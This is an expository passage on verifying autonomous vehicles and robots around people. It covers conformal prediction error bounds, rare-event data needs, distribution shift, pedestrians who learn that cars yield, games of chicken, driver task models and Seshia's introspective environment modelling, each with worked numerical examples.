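Another simulator, CrashSim, is also designed to produce a realistic mix of crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that CrashSim generates types of crash in proportions close to those in real data. This makes the set of tests more representative, but the proportions don't show how often crashes happen per mile driven.

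### Error bounds from held-out data

Conformal prediction is another way to get guarantees from data. It takes any program that predicts people's movements and measures the program's errors on data not used to train it, without needing a model of how people behave. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to use it both to verify systems before use and to control them safely.

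Suppose a program predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. An engineer tests it on 99 pedestrians from the held-out data and sorts the errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 0.8 m and the next pedestrian comes from the same source as the other 99, the program's error for that pedestrian will be at most 0.8 m with a probability of at least 95%. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in the first 95 it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the original errors.

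A verifier can then check that the car stays out of a disc of radius 0.8 m around the predicted position. The reachable set of someone who walks at up to 2 m/s has a radius of 4 m after two seconds, so the learned disc has a twenty-fifth of the area.

The same idea works for errors in perception. Distance estimates from a camera may be accurate at 10 m and poor at 80 m, and a single error bound would have to be wide enough to cover both. Two papers from 2025, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use bounds that vary with the system's state and combine them with conventional verification.

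The 95% is an average over all pedestrians. The bound could hold for every adult and fail for every child if children made up less than 5% of the data. It can also fail one time in twenty, which is far too often for a car that passes thousands of people. To bring the failure rate down to 1 in 100,000, the engineer would need at least 99,999 held-out examples, and the bound would then be the largest prediction error among them.

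### How much data a rare event needs

Probability ranges also require a lot of data. Suilen and colleagues describe how to build them with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for the margin of error in an observed frequency. The formula works for any probability but requires more data than necessary when the probability is tiny. It requires about 4.6 billion observed passes to estimate the chance of a fatal step-out to within 2 in 100,000 at 95% confidence.

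Methods designed for rare events need much less data. Nine dangerous step-outs in 300,000 passes would give a 95% range of about 1.4 to 5.7 in 100,000, close to the range in the kerb example. Seeing none in 60,000 passes would put the upper bound at 5 in 100,000. Researchers could collect such data from recordings by counting step-outs that would have been fatal if the car had been passing. But each range applies to one type of situation, and a model of a city contains many types. If the model has 100 learned ranges, each needs a confidence level of about 99.95% to give 95% confidence that all of them are right.

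Events that never appear in the data cause a different problem, because their probability ranges may start at zero, which leaves open whether they can happen at all. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification is easier when no range runs from zero to a positive number. Every transition in the model then remains possible whatever values the opponent picks, and efficient methods for ordinary MDPs still apply. The paper's tools handled models of a drone and a spacecraft with up to 14.9 million transitions.

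Bahmani and colleagues note that models learned from experience naturally have this convenient form, because every observed step gets a positive probability. Relying on this is risky when modeling pedestrians, because a movement that nobody has recorded gets no range and the model becomes an under-approximation. Giving the movement a range that starts at zero keeps the model complete but makes complex requirements harder to check.

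### Events that depend on each other

The formula for 1,000 passes treats them as independent and equally risky. Suppose the average risk is 3 in 100,000, but all of it comes from the school run, which accounts for one pass in a hundred. The chance of a fatal step-out on those passes is then 3 in 1,000. A car whose 1,000 passes are a random sample of the day has a risk of about 3%, but one that makes them all during the school run has a risk of 95%, which can't be calculated from the average alone.

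The remedy is to add the time of day to the model's states, so that the school run gets its own range. This divides the data into smaller groups, which makes each range wider. The remedy also works only if somebody realises that the time of day matters.

Dependence between the uncertain probabilities themselves is less dangerous. Two crossings on the same street may both be risky for the same reason, yet most verification methods treat their probability ranges as unrelated. This is safe because it lets the opponent choose the worst value for each crossing separately. It can be too pessimistic, for example when people who use one crossing never use the other, so the two risks cannot both be high. Suilen and colleagues report that allowing for such links in general makes the calculation NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known.

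The worst case is also the same whether the chance of a step-out is fixed but unknown or varies within its range from one pass to the next. In the kerb example, the upper limit is 4.9% either way.

### Whether the result is still a proof

A guarantee based on learned ranges combines two statements. Let θ stand for the true probabilities and Θ for the set that the ranges allow:

- For every θ in Θ, the probability of a violation is at most ε.
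- With confidence 1 − δ, the true θ lies in Θ.

The first statement is a theorem about the model, and a computer can prove it as rigorously as any other theorem. The second comes from statistics. Together they give a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, in which ε is the tolerated risk and δ is the chance that the data were misleading. Puggelli and colleagues write that such guarantees are "only as good as the estimated model".

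Proofs about device drivers also relied on a factual claim, that the model of Windows allowed everything Windows does. But the documentation of an interface describes every copy of that version of Windows. A range learned from pedestrians describes how they behaved where and when somebody recorded them, and it applies elsewhere or later only if people still behave the same way.

### When the road differs from the data

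Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data and the conditions of use. For example, a proof might limit a car's risk of a fatal step-out to 5 in 100,000 per pass on one street. If the car moves to a street outside a stadium, where the chance is ten times higher, the proof doesn't cover the new street, and the risk over 1,000 passes rises from 4.9% to 39%.

Even a very small shift between the data and the road can matter when the guarantee concerns rare events. Suppose that no event's probability differs by more than d between the two. If conformal prediction guarantees a failure rate of at most δ on the data, the rate on the road is at most δ + d. With δ at 5% and d at 0.1%, the limit rises only to 5.1%. But with δ at 1 in 100,000, the same shift raises the limit to 101 in 100,000.

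Some versions of conformal prediction allow for distribution shift, but the engineer has to specify in advance how large the shift might be. New recordings can reveal a large shift after it has happened, but they are much less useful for detecting a shift that affects one pedestrian in a thousand, because noticing it takes thousands of observations.

Engineers can reduce the problem by collecting data on the streets where the car will drive and updating the ranges regularly. But making more recordings before the car arrives cannot solve it completely, because those recordings show how people behave around human drivers, and people may behave differently once they know how the automated car responds.

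## People who react to the system

People on a street are trying to get somewhere, so they watch an approaching car, guess what it will do next, and act on the guess. A device driver's environment doesn't react this way, because Windows follows the same interface whichever driver the user installs.

The formula S ∥ E ⊨ Φ already allows for some reaction. E can include a pedestrian who steps back when the car comes close, and the verifier then runs the two together. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe such a pedestrian with the equation

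y<sub>t+1</sub> = f(y<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, u<sub>t</sub>, ν<sub>t</sub>)

where y is the pedestrian's state, x is the car's state, u is the car's action and ν (the Greek letter nu) stands for the pedestrian's own intentions, which vary at random. Engineers who knew f could check any controller against it. What they usually have is recordings of people's paths, and those paths depend on how the car was driving at the time.

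Let E(S) be a model of how people behave around controller S. The difficulty then has three steps:

- Engineers record people around an existing controller S<sub>1</sub> and fit the model E(S<sub>1</sub>).
- They use it to prove that a new controller is safe: S<sub>2</sub> ∥ E(S<sub>1</sub>) ⊨ Φ.
- The claim they need on the road is S<sub>2</sub> ∥ E(S<sub>2</sub>) ⊨ Φ.

The proof carries over only if E(S<sub>1</sub>) allows everything that people do around S<sub>2</sub>. People also learn from one encounter to the next, which changes f itself. A model that assumes only physical limits avoids both problems, since no controller can make people run faster than they are able to. But that model forces the car to pass the kerb at walking pace.

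### Pedestrians who learn that the car yields

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb loses 4 seconds by waiting for a car to pass, and considers stepping in front of a car that does not yield as bad as losing 60 seconds. If q is the chance that the car will not yield, stepping out is worthwhile when 60q < 4, which means when q is below 1 in 15. The pedestrian starts with even odds and, after seeing n cars yield and k cars not yield, estimates

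q = (k + 1) / (n + k + 2)

An automated car that yields to everyone at the kerb never increases k. After 13 encounters, q is exactly 1/15 and the pedestrian still waits. After 14, q falls to 1/16, and from then on the pedestrian steps out every time.

This changes the risk even though the car's software hasn't changed. Suppose people step out on 1% of passes at first, and the car fails to stop for one step-out in 100,000. The chance of hitting someone is then 1 in 10 million per pass. Once someone steps out on every pass, the chance is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher. Trips also take longer. On a 500-metre street with 20 people waiting to cross, 20 stops of 8 seconds each lengthen a 50-second drive to three and a half minutes.

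Making the car more assertive creates a different danger, because people expect the new controller to behave like the old one. A pedestrian who has seen 50 cars yield will step out three times in front of cars that no longer yield before q rises above 1/15 again.

A game-theoretic model of crossings that Adam Millard-Ball developed at UC Santa Cruz suggests that pedestrians will be able to act "with impunity" around cars designed to avoid risk. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) raises the same concern about experiments, where participants who expect the car to stop may step out at once instead of being cautious.

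However, people do not always take advantage of the system. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) reports a field study of about 300 interactions, in which pedestrians changed their path for the vehicle in 36% of cases, moved aside for it in 13%, and stopped to let it pass in 7%. Which way people adapt therefore has to be measured for each vehicle and place.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has already changed its controller on public roads. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive ones disrupted traffic in busy San Francisco. Pedestrians had not necessarily learned to push in front of the cars, but one had formed his expectations around an earlier version of the system. He described his surprise when a Waymo began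 to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front on a crosswalk.

### Games of chicken

One way to predict such changes is to model what people want instead of what they have done. Game theory does this by giving each side an objective and looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest version, a car and a pedestrian each choose once whether to yield or go. A side that yields loses 1 second. A side that goes loses nothing if the other yields and C seconds if both go. At the equilibrium where both choose at random, each goes with probability 1/C, because going then loses C × 1/C = 1 second on average, the same as yielding. If C is 100, each side goes 1% of the time, and both go once in 10,000 encounters on average. The 1% chance that one side will go is enough to stop the other from always going first.

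In Sequential Chicken, a model that Charles Fox and others proposed in 2018, two sides repeatedly choose whether to yield as they approach the point where their paths cross. Each path is divided into boxes, and in every turn each side moves one box (slow) or two (fast). A program works backwards from the crossing point to calculate how likely each side should be to slow down at every pair of positions. This likelihood rises as the two get closer, but some chance of not yielding always remains.

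In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tried the model on a real vehicle. They asked 27 volunteers to cross its path 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle drove at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the volunteers had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to match. A passenger held down a switch that would stop the vehicle at once if released. The controller assumed that a collision would be as bad for either side as a 100-second delay.

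The recordings contained 572 moments at which the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. The pedestrian passed first in 57% of them, but this is weak evidence about real streets, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. Between 4 m and 1 m from the crossing point, pedestrians became more likely to slow down as they approached, much as the model predicts. Within 1 m, nearly all of them yielded, whereas the model predicts that about half would.

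The collision cost that best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour was only 3 seconds. In the one-round game, this would mean going a third of the time instead of 1%. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding an uncomfortable near miss more than an injury, since the vehicle was very slow and a passenger was ready to stop it. The passenger had to do so three times, and all three volunteers said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that protection. The safety measure, which was part of the system, therefore changed the behaviour under study.

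A controller of this kind conflicts with the usual safety property. It deters people by sometimes not yielding, so a verifier will find runs that end in a collision. Soni and Fox's remedy is to threaten people's personal space instead of their bodies, which would let Φ forbid contact but permit near misses. The proof would then need a brake that always works at the last moment, and people who find out about that brake may stop taking the threat seriously, as the three volunteers did. The experiment did not compare the vehicle with one that always yields, so it does not show how much the threat reduces freezing.

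### Checking only rational behaviour

A verifier can use people's goals without predicting their exact moves. Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2022), in *Pareto-Rational Verification*, propose this for environments that include human drivers, for whom a faithful model of behaviour may be impossible to write. Their method has three parts:

1. The engineer fixes the system's behaviour and lists the environment's goals.
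2. Each run achieves some of those goals. A run is Pareto-optimal if no other run against the same system achieves all of them and at least one more.
3. The verifier checks that the system meets its requirement in every Pareto-optimal run and ignores the rest.

In one example, a self-driving car has to cross a junction without an accident. The environment consists of two other cars and the traffic lights. The environment's goals include turning every light green eventually, getting cars across without accidents, and letting several cross at once. If another driver rams the self-driving car for no reason, the environment achieves fewer of these goals than it could have, so that run does not count against the self-driving car.

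This approach accounts for the dependence of E on S because the verifier works out the rational runs afresh for each controller. Only the goals have to stay the same. For requirements in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for properties of runs, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as ordinary model checking is. A similar check that uses Nash equilibria can take doubly exponential time.

The weakness of assuming that people act rationally is that rational people will get out of the way of a reckless car. If a car never yields at a junction and the other drivers have room to avoid it, doing so best serves their goals. Every run the verifier considers is then free of accidents, so it approves the car, even though only the other drivers are preventing collisions. The result also doesn't cover anyone who is distracted, misjudges a gap, or has a goal that the engineer left out.

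### Predictions that widen after a surprise

A less demanding assumption is that people usually, but not always, do what serves their goals. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, use a common formula for this kind of noisy or bounded rationality. The probability that a person in state z with goal g takes action u is

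π(u | z; β, g) = exp(β Q(z, u; g)) / Σ<sub>u′</sub> exp(β Q(z, u′; g))

Q measures how well the action serves the goal, and β measures how closely the person's choices follow Q. The person nearly always takes the best action when β is large, but every action becomes equally likely as β approaches zero.

The robot knows neither the person's goal nor β. It starts with several candidates for each and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step the person takes. This lets it infer where the person is heading and how far to trust its own model. Jaime Fisac and co-authors introduced the idea of inferring that trust in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018).

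Suppose a person is walking towards a shelf, and at each step can either carry on or turn into the robot's path. Turning is worth 3 units less on the Q scale. With the three values of β that Lu and colleagues use as an example, the chance of a turn is:

| β | Chance of turning at each step |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.2% |
| 0.1 | 42.6% |

If the robot starts by giving each value of β equal weight, it predicts a turn with a probability of 20.6%. After the person takes ten steps straight ahead, most of the weight is on the highest β and the prediction falls to 3.5%. If the person then turns once, the predicted probability of a turn at the next step rises to 14.7%. One of the planners that Lu and colleagues use adds a large penalty wherever the chance of a collision is at least 10%. If a turn would cause a collision, that planner would ignore the possibility when the prediction is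 3.5% and avoid it when the prediction is 14.7%.

Earlier versions of the method were slow to compute. Robots that used them had to move slowly and dealt with at most two people. Lu and colleagues simulate many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor, which makes the calculation about 300 times faster and produces 125 predictions per second. They demonstrated the faster version with a robot moving among several people.

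The robot still learns that a person may behave unexpectedly only after the person has done so, as in the scheme by Yang and colleagues that widens its limits after a driver exceeds them. A threshold of 10% is also far above the risks of 1 in 100,000 that matter on a road. In Lu and colleagues' worked example, Q depends only on effort and the distance to the goal and has no term for the robot, so a person who steps aside to let the robot pass appears less rational. The model can detect that its predictions are wrong, but it can't identify the person's reaction to the robot as the cause.

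### The driver inside the loop

In the emergency braking example, the driver belongs to E along with the pedestrians, but has far more power over the outcome. A pedestrian can only walk into the car's path, while the driver can steer into a wall or switch off the brake assistant. If the model lets the driver do anything at any moment, no design passes verification unless it takes away the driver's controls. The result then doesn't help an engineer choose between a clear dashboard and a confusing one, because both fail.

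Task models reduce this freedom. They list the steps an operator should carry out, the order of those steps and the signals that prompt them, and they may add a few typical slips, such as skipping or repeating a step. The verifier then searches for accidents that a well-meaning operator could cause. John Rushby and Matthew Bolton helped develop this use of model checking.

It is particularly good at finding mode confusion, in which the operator is mistaken about what the automation is doing. Consider adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. In a simple model, the system is either on or off, and the driver believes that it is either on or off. The driver's belief changes only when the driver presses the button or notices a signal. A model checker could then find this run:

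1. The driver switches the system on, so the belief is correct.
2. The driver brakes for a bend, which switches the system off without a sound.
3. The driver accelerates again and still believes that it is on.
4. Traffic ahead slows, and the driver waits for the car to brake.

The driver need not be malicious or even careless at any step of this run, and the run suggests a repair, such as a chime when the system switches off. If the model let the driver do anything, this run would be hard to find among thousands in which the driver simply crashes the car.

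The slips in a task model have to match the ones people make. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013) cites a finding that up to a third of drivers had at some point forgotten whether their adaptive cruise control was on. A task model without forgetting would under-approximate the behaviour of all those drivers.

Shaikh and Krishnan model a convoy of vehicles with adaptive cruise control. Their driver tires with time and difficult terrain, and so reacts more slowly. The reaction time also depends on whether the driver gives commands by speech, text or joystick. They took the figures from published experiments, but no experiment showed how fatigue and terrain combine, so they wrote several candidate formulas and had the model checker try all of them. If the vehicles keep a safe distance under every candidate, the result holds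 as long as one of the candidates is correct.

The tool checks only runs up to a fixed length, so a "safe" result does not cover longer ones. Shaikh and Krishnan also do not test whether their driver model is accurate. They regard it as a record of assumptions about the driver, which at least lets others dispute those assumptions.

#### How long a driver may take

Reaction time matters most when an automated car asks its driver to take over. Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, summarise the standard levels of driving automation. At level 2, the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene immediately. At level 3, the driver may watch a film but must still be able to intervene "within some limited time". A proof that relies on the driver needs a specific figure for that time limit.

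Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s has to stop before a closed lane, and the driver will brake at 5 m/s² after taking over. Braking takes 90 m, and the car covers another 30 m for every second before the driver responds:

| Longest response time allowed | Distance at which the car must ask |
|---|---|
| 2 s | 150 m |
| 5 s | 240 m |
| 10 s | 390 m |
| 30 s | 990 m |

A car whose sensors detect the closure from 200 m away can therefore give the driver 3.7 seconds to respond. An average response time of 3 seconds would not justify the proof, because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. Response times probably vary widely, since fatigue affects reactions and, as Shaikh and Krishnan note, adaptive cruise control itself can delay them. The 2014 simulator study also found that distraction affected some drivers much more than others.

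No finite limit on response time covers a driver who has fallen asleep. An engineer can either accept a small probability that the driver responds too late or give the car a way to stop safely without help. The second option corresponds to level 4 automation, where the vehicle must be able to abort the drive safely if it cannot hand over control. That removes the driver's response time from the proof, but the car then has to handle the road and the people on it on its own.

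### Guarantees that need renewing

Sceptics can argue that no model of people is reliable enough to support a guarantee. Camara and colleagues concluded in 2020 that how to model pedestrians psychologically and socially was still an open research question, and people can change their behaviour after a model is finished. Seshia and colleagues also doubt that anyone will prove such systems unconditionally safe.

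The reply is that a guarantee can state its conditions and that engineers can renew it when those conditions change. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) aims to keep the probability of a dangerous failure below one in a million per hour, with a stated confidence, for a workspace and a distribution of human movements that the engineers define in advance. An employer can at least control who enters a factory workspace and train them, but a city cannot do this with pedestrians.

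Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues developed a way to use conformal prediction to renew a guarantee whenever the controller changes. The car starts with a safety margin that is large enough, and then repeats these steps:

1. It drives with the current controller and records people's paths.
2. Software measures how far the paths stray from the predictions and finds the error that covers, for example, 90% of them.
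3. It adds an allowance for how much people might react to the next controller.
4. It uses the sum as the new margin and calculates the next controller from it.

The allowance is a number κ times the change in the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 m, the measured error is 0.8 m and κ is 0.5. The next margin m must satisfy m ≥ 0.8 + 0.5 × (2 − m), so it can shrink to 1.2 m. If the error stays at 0.8 m, the following margin can shrink to about 0.93 m. The car's margin shrinks in steps small enough that the guarantee still holds after each one.

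They tested this in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with 1,000 runs per round. The program that predicted the pedestrian's path deliberately ignored this reaction. When the margin was calibrated only once, the share of paths that stayed within it fell to almost zero, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating every round without the allowance also missed the target in the early rounds. With the allowance, the share stayed at the target while the margin shrank and then stabilized. A path outside the margin does not necessarily mean a collision, particularly since this pedestrian always moves away from the car.

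Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, found that an outdated margin can be too large as well as too small. They simulated two or three vehicles that avoid one another, and compared a single calibration with four rounds in which they both recalibrated the margin and retrained the prediction program:

| | Two vehicles, once | Two vehicles, repeated | Three vehicles, once | Three vehicles, repeated |
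|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable share of positions outside the margin | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Actual share | 0.3% | 4.1% | 40.4% | 7.1% |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Runs that reached the goal in time without a collision | 90.5% | 97% | 88.5% | 97% |

The single calibration was so cautious with two vehicles that they sometimes blocked each other, and with three vehicles it missed its target by a factor of four. Repeating the calibration without retraining the prediction program gave 11% with three vehicles, just over the limit. The margins began to drift again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds, so recalibrating does not always produce a stable result.

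The "people" in both studies are programs. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) also uses simulated people, and it sets the robot's margin based on how they react to the robot's latest plan. The paper points out that data from crowds without a robot don't show how differently people react to one, but a simulator that gets those reactions wrong will also produce the wrong margin.

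The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also relies on the assumption that a small change in the car's behaviour causes only a small change in people's behaviour. Someone who waits for a car travelling at 6 m/s but crosses in front of one travelling at 5.9 m/s violates this assumption, because a tiny difference in the car's speed changes that person's position by several metres. Decisions about whether to cross are often this abrupt.

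Conditional guarantees are therefore possible, but the amount of data they need depends on how rare the failure has to be. A thousand runs are enough to check a 90% target. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, engineers would have to collect roughly 100,000 new examples for each new controller, and people may keep learning while they do. The pedestrian who waits 14 times and then steps out could pass 14 rounds of recalibration without showing any sign of the change.

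## Scenes whose variables cannot all be listed

The models of pedestrians and drivers described so far all list what is in the scene, then limit how those things may behave. On an open street, the list may be incomplete. A mattress can fall off a lorry, a dog can run out between parked cars, and ice can form on a bend. Verification covers none of these unless somebody has put them in the model.

### Three levels of uncertainty

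Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, distinguishes three things that engineers may not know about an environment:

| Unknown | What the engineers do know | Example at the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The variables and the rules by which they change | The pedestrian's top speed |
| Dynamics | The variables | How the pedestrian's position will change |
| Variables | Neither | What else could enter the road |

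Engineers can estimate an unknown parameter from data or give it a range. If they do not know the dynamics, they can let the listed variables change in any physically possible way, though this causes false alarms. Neither method helps with a variable that is missing from the model, because the verifier cannot vary it. The omission leads to missed failures rather than false alarms.

Let x stand for the listed variables and w for everything else in the real scene. A proof about x carries over to reality under two conditions:

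- Whatever w does, x changes only in ways that the model allows.
- The property Φ depends only on x.

Ice can break the first condition. The car in the kerb example brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 15 m to stop from 10 m/s. On ice, where it can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 30 m. If the model fixes the braking rate at 5 m/s², the verifier will approve a car that slides 15 m too far, however much freedom the model gives the pedestrian. If the model instead lets the rate take any value from 2 to 5 m/s², it covers ice, wet leaves and worn tyres without listing them. An unlisted variable is harmless if it acts only through a listed variable whose allowed range is wide enough. Windows, for example, has countless internal variables, but they affect a device driver only through the listed calls and values.

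The mattress breaks the second condition. If Φ forbids only hitting pedestrians and vehicles, a run in which the car hits a mattress does not violate it. When a variable is missing, the verifier returns "yes" and an engineer has nothing to investigate, whereas a false alarm at least provides a run to examine.

### Why camera images are not a usable interface

A car's software has a fixed interface, because the street can affect it only through the sensors. A camera's variables can even be listed in full, since they are its pixel values. But the number of possible 1000-by-600-pixel images has about 4.3 million digits.

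Even if the number of images were manageable, a model that allows any image at any moment would include a run in which a pedestrian stands in the lane while the camera shows an empty road. A car that relies on the camera could then pass verification only by never moving. To exclude that run, the engineer needs a rule for which images are possible when a pedestrian is there. The rule has to cover clothing, lighting, weather and dirt on the lens, which brings back the list the engineer was trying to avoid.

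Verifiers for neural networks usually take one image and let every pixel vary slightly. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that if the pixels can vary enough to include the night-time version of a daytime image, the resulting set also includes images that no camera could produce.

The alternative is a semantic description, which generates images from a few meaningful quantities. For their emergency braking system, Dreossi and colleagues varied the brightness of the picture, the distance to the car ahead and that car's position across the road. They first analysed the rest of the system with two hypothetical detectors, one always right and one always wrong. Mistakes matter in situations where the choice of detector changes whether the system is safe, so the search for misclassified images can concentrate on those situations. *Semantic Adversarial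 Deep Learning* (2018) gives two examples of misclassified images, one where the other car is too far away to be a hazard and one where it is slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to risk breaching the safe distance.

Position, distance and brightness leave out most of what is in a street scene. A detector that fails only on white trailers, or only when there are raindrops on the lens, could pass verification for every combination of the three.

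### A steering network in fog

Ghalan and colleagues tested how far such a description can go with a single quantity. They trained small neural networks to steer a simulated car using only camera images. The car drove at a constant 20 miles per hour on a highway and an urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and another in clear conditions, fog, darkness and low sun.

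At points along each route, they captured a clear image and a disturbed image from exactly the same position and blended them:

x(s) = x<sub>clear</sub> + s (x<sub>disturbed</sub> − x<sub>clear</sub>), with s between 0 and 1

Ghalan and colleagues then used bound propagation, which calculates from the network's weights a range containing every steering command the network could give for any s. They averaged the shift in steering along the route and compared the average with a limit. The car has 67 cm of room on each side of its lane, and a constant steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses that up in 1.85 seconds. They chose 1.85 seconds by observing when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, so the link between the bound and actual driving is partly empirical.

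They compared the results with simulated drives for 12 combinations of network, road and disturbance:

| Verifier's answer | Stayed in lane | Left the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5 | 0 |
| Refused | 2 | 5 |

Both refusals of cars that stayed in lane involve the more broadly trained network on the arterial road. Its steering exceeds the limit by about 20%, but only if the fog or darkness changes strength independently at each of 133 points, always in the direction that adds to the error. Real fog is very unlikely to vary this way, so these refusals resemble spurious counterexamples.

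On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's steering shifted most in conditions between the captured ones. Full-strength fog shifted the steering by 69% of the limit, but fog at 41% strength shifted it by 101%. In low sun, the shift was 37% of the limit at full strength and 187% at 60% strength. Both cases would have passed a check of only the captured images. Ghalan and colleagues use the intermediate shifts to explain why the car left its lane on every lap in these conditions, but the laps used full-strength fog and low sun, for which the calculated shift was within the limit. Something else must have contributed. The car may have taken pictures from positions outside the calculation as it drifted.

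The method also had to leave out rain, because the simulator draws it with randomness that a blend of two images cannot represent. Even for fog, a half-and-half blend may not match what a camera would record in thinner fog.

### Deriving the assumption from the system

Seshia and colleagues proposed introspective environment modelling, in which engineers start by analysing the car instead of the world around it. They find a condition under which the car is safe, and the car checks that condition while it drives.

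In Seshia's formal version, x<sub>S</sub> is the system's state, y is its sensor readings and z is its outputs. The sensor model Σ is the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce in some environment. Given S, Σ and Φ, the problem is to find an environment assumption Ψ(x<sub>S</sub>, y, z) such that

S ⊨ (Ψ ⟹ Φ) in every environment consistent with Σ

The arrow means "implies". Ψ contains no environment variables, so nobody has to list them. The requirement people care about, Φ*, does involve the environment, for example by forbidding collisions with anything. Engineers therefore need a version, Φ, that refers only to what the system can measure, and S must satisfy Φ* whenever it satisfies Φ.

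Ψ should also be quick to check, ideally in constant time and memory, and it should fail well before Φ does, so that the system has time to react. It should be as weak as possible. Otherwise, Ψ could be "false", which implies anything, and the alarm would never stop. Seshia and colleagues add that a human operator should be able to understand Ψ. The weakest assumption may be too complicated to check or explain, so engineers may have to settle for a stronger one.

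This approach can handle some things that nobody thought of. A laser scanner (lidar) measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, so the condition "nothing in my lane for the next 40 m" covers both mattresses and dogs. But the step from Φ to Φ* fails without warning for any object that the scanner does not register. Somebody also has to write the model Σ. Seshia expects this to be easier than modelling the environment, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments.

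### Slow cars in the next lane

Seshia gives the example of an automated car travelling at 20 m/s in an empty lane, past a slow queue of five cars, A to E, in the lane to its right. Any of the five might pull out. The automated car can stop in 40 m, and C, D and E are farther away than that. The lanes are 3 m wide and the cars at most 2 m, so a car in the middle of its lane has to move at least 1 m sideways to touch the automated car.

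Seshia gives the automated car 2 seconds to stop and concludes that it can avoid a collision if A moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and B at less than 0.5 m/s. But a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 40 m in 2 seconds only if it does not brake at all. With constant braking, its average speed while stopping is 10 m/s, so it needs 4 seconds. A neighbour can cross the 1 m gap in that time at only 0.25 m/s, so a limit that protects the car until it has stopped is

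v<sub>side</sub> < 0.25 m/s for every car within 40 m

The correction matters because the automated car can hit a vehicle that drifts more slowly than the original limit. Suppose the queue is almost stationary, B's rear bumper is 35 m ahead and B drifts sideways at 0.49 m/s, just under that limit. B crosses the gap in about 2 seconds. Even if the automated car brakes from the start, it reaches B after 2.6 seconds and hits it at 7 m/s.

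The limit must also fall as the gap shrinks. For a gap of g metres it is g/4 m/s, so a neighbour 0.4 m away may drift at no more than 0.1 m/s. Driving more slowly raises the limit. At 10 m/s, with the same brakes, the automated car stops in 2 seconds and 10 m, so the limit for a 1 m gap rises to 0.5 m/s and applies only to cars within 10 m.

Even the corrected limit does not guarantee safety. The monitor measures how fast a neighbouring car is moving sideways now, but the proof holds only if that speed stays low for the next 4 seconds. Suppose a driver 25 m ahead suddenly swerves out at 1 m/s. The alarm sounds and the automated car brakes immediately, but it still hits the other car at about 12 m/s.

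To raise the alarm earlier, the monitor would have to predict the swerve, which means modelling the driver after all. It could instead raise an alarm whenever any car is within 40 m in the next lane. That would give enough warning, but the alarm would sound continuously beside a queue of cars.

### Warning a driver in time

Working out such assumptions by hand is tedious. Seshia's other example does it automatically, using a method from his earlier work with Wenchao Li, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry. In the example, car A has to keep car B in view on a two-lane road divided into numbered squares. A can see two squares ahead unless something blocks its view. In each step, A and a third car, C, can advance up to two squares, and B can advance one. If A is about to lose sight of B, it must hand control to its human driver in time.

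The method treats this as a game between system and environment. If A had a strategy that always worked, it would need no assumption. But C can move between A and B, blocking both A's view and its path, so the environment has a winning strategy. The software turns that strategy into an assumption:

1. It draws a graph of all the ways in which the environment can force a failure. Each node is a situation and each edge is one step.
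2. It merges loops into single nodes, so that every path leads from the start towards a failure.
3. It gives each edge a weight, which represents the cost of raising an alarm there.
4. It looks for the cheapest set of edges that separates the start from every failure, using only edges at least T steps before a failure. This is a minimum cut.
5. It turns each edge in the cut into a condition of the form "if the cars are here now, they will not be there next".

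With T set to one step, the resulting assumption has three parts. All of them start with A on square 4, B on square 6 and C on square 1, which is in the other lane and slightly behind A. In the next step, the following must not happen:

- B moves to square 8 and C to square 5.
- B stays on square 6 and C moves to square 3.
- B stays on square 6 and C moves to square 5.

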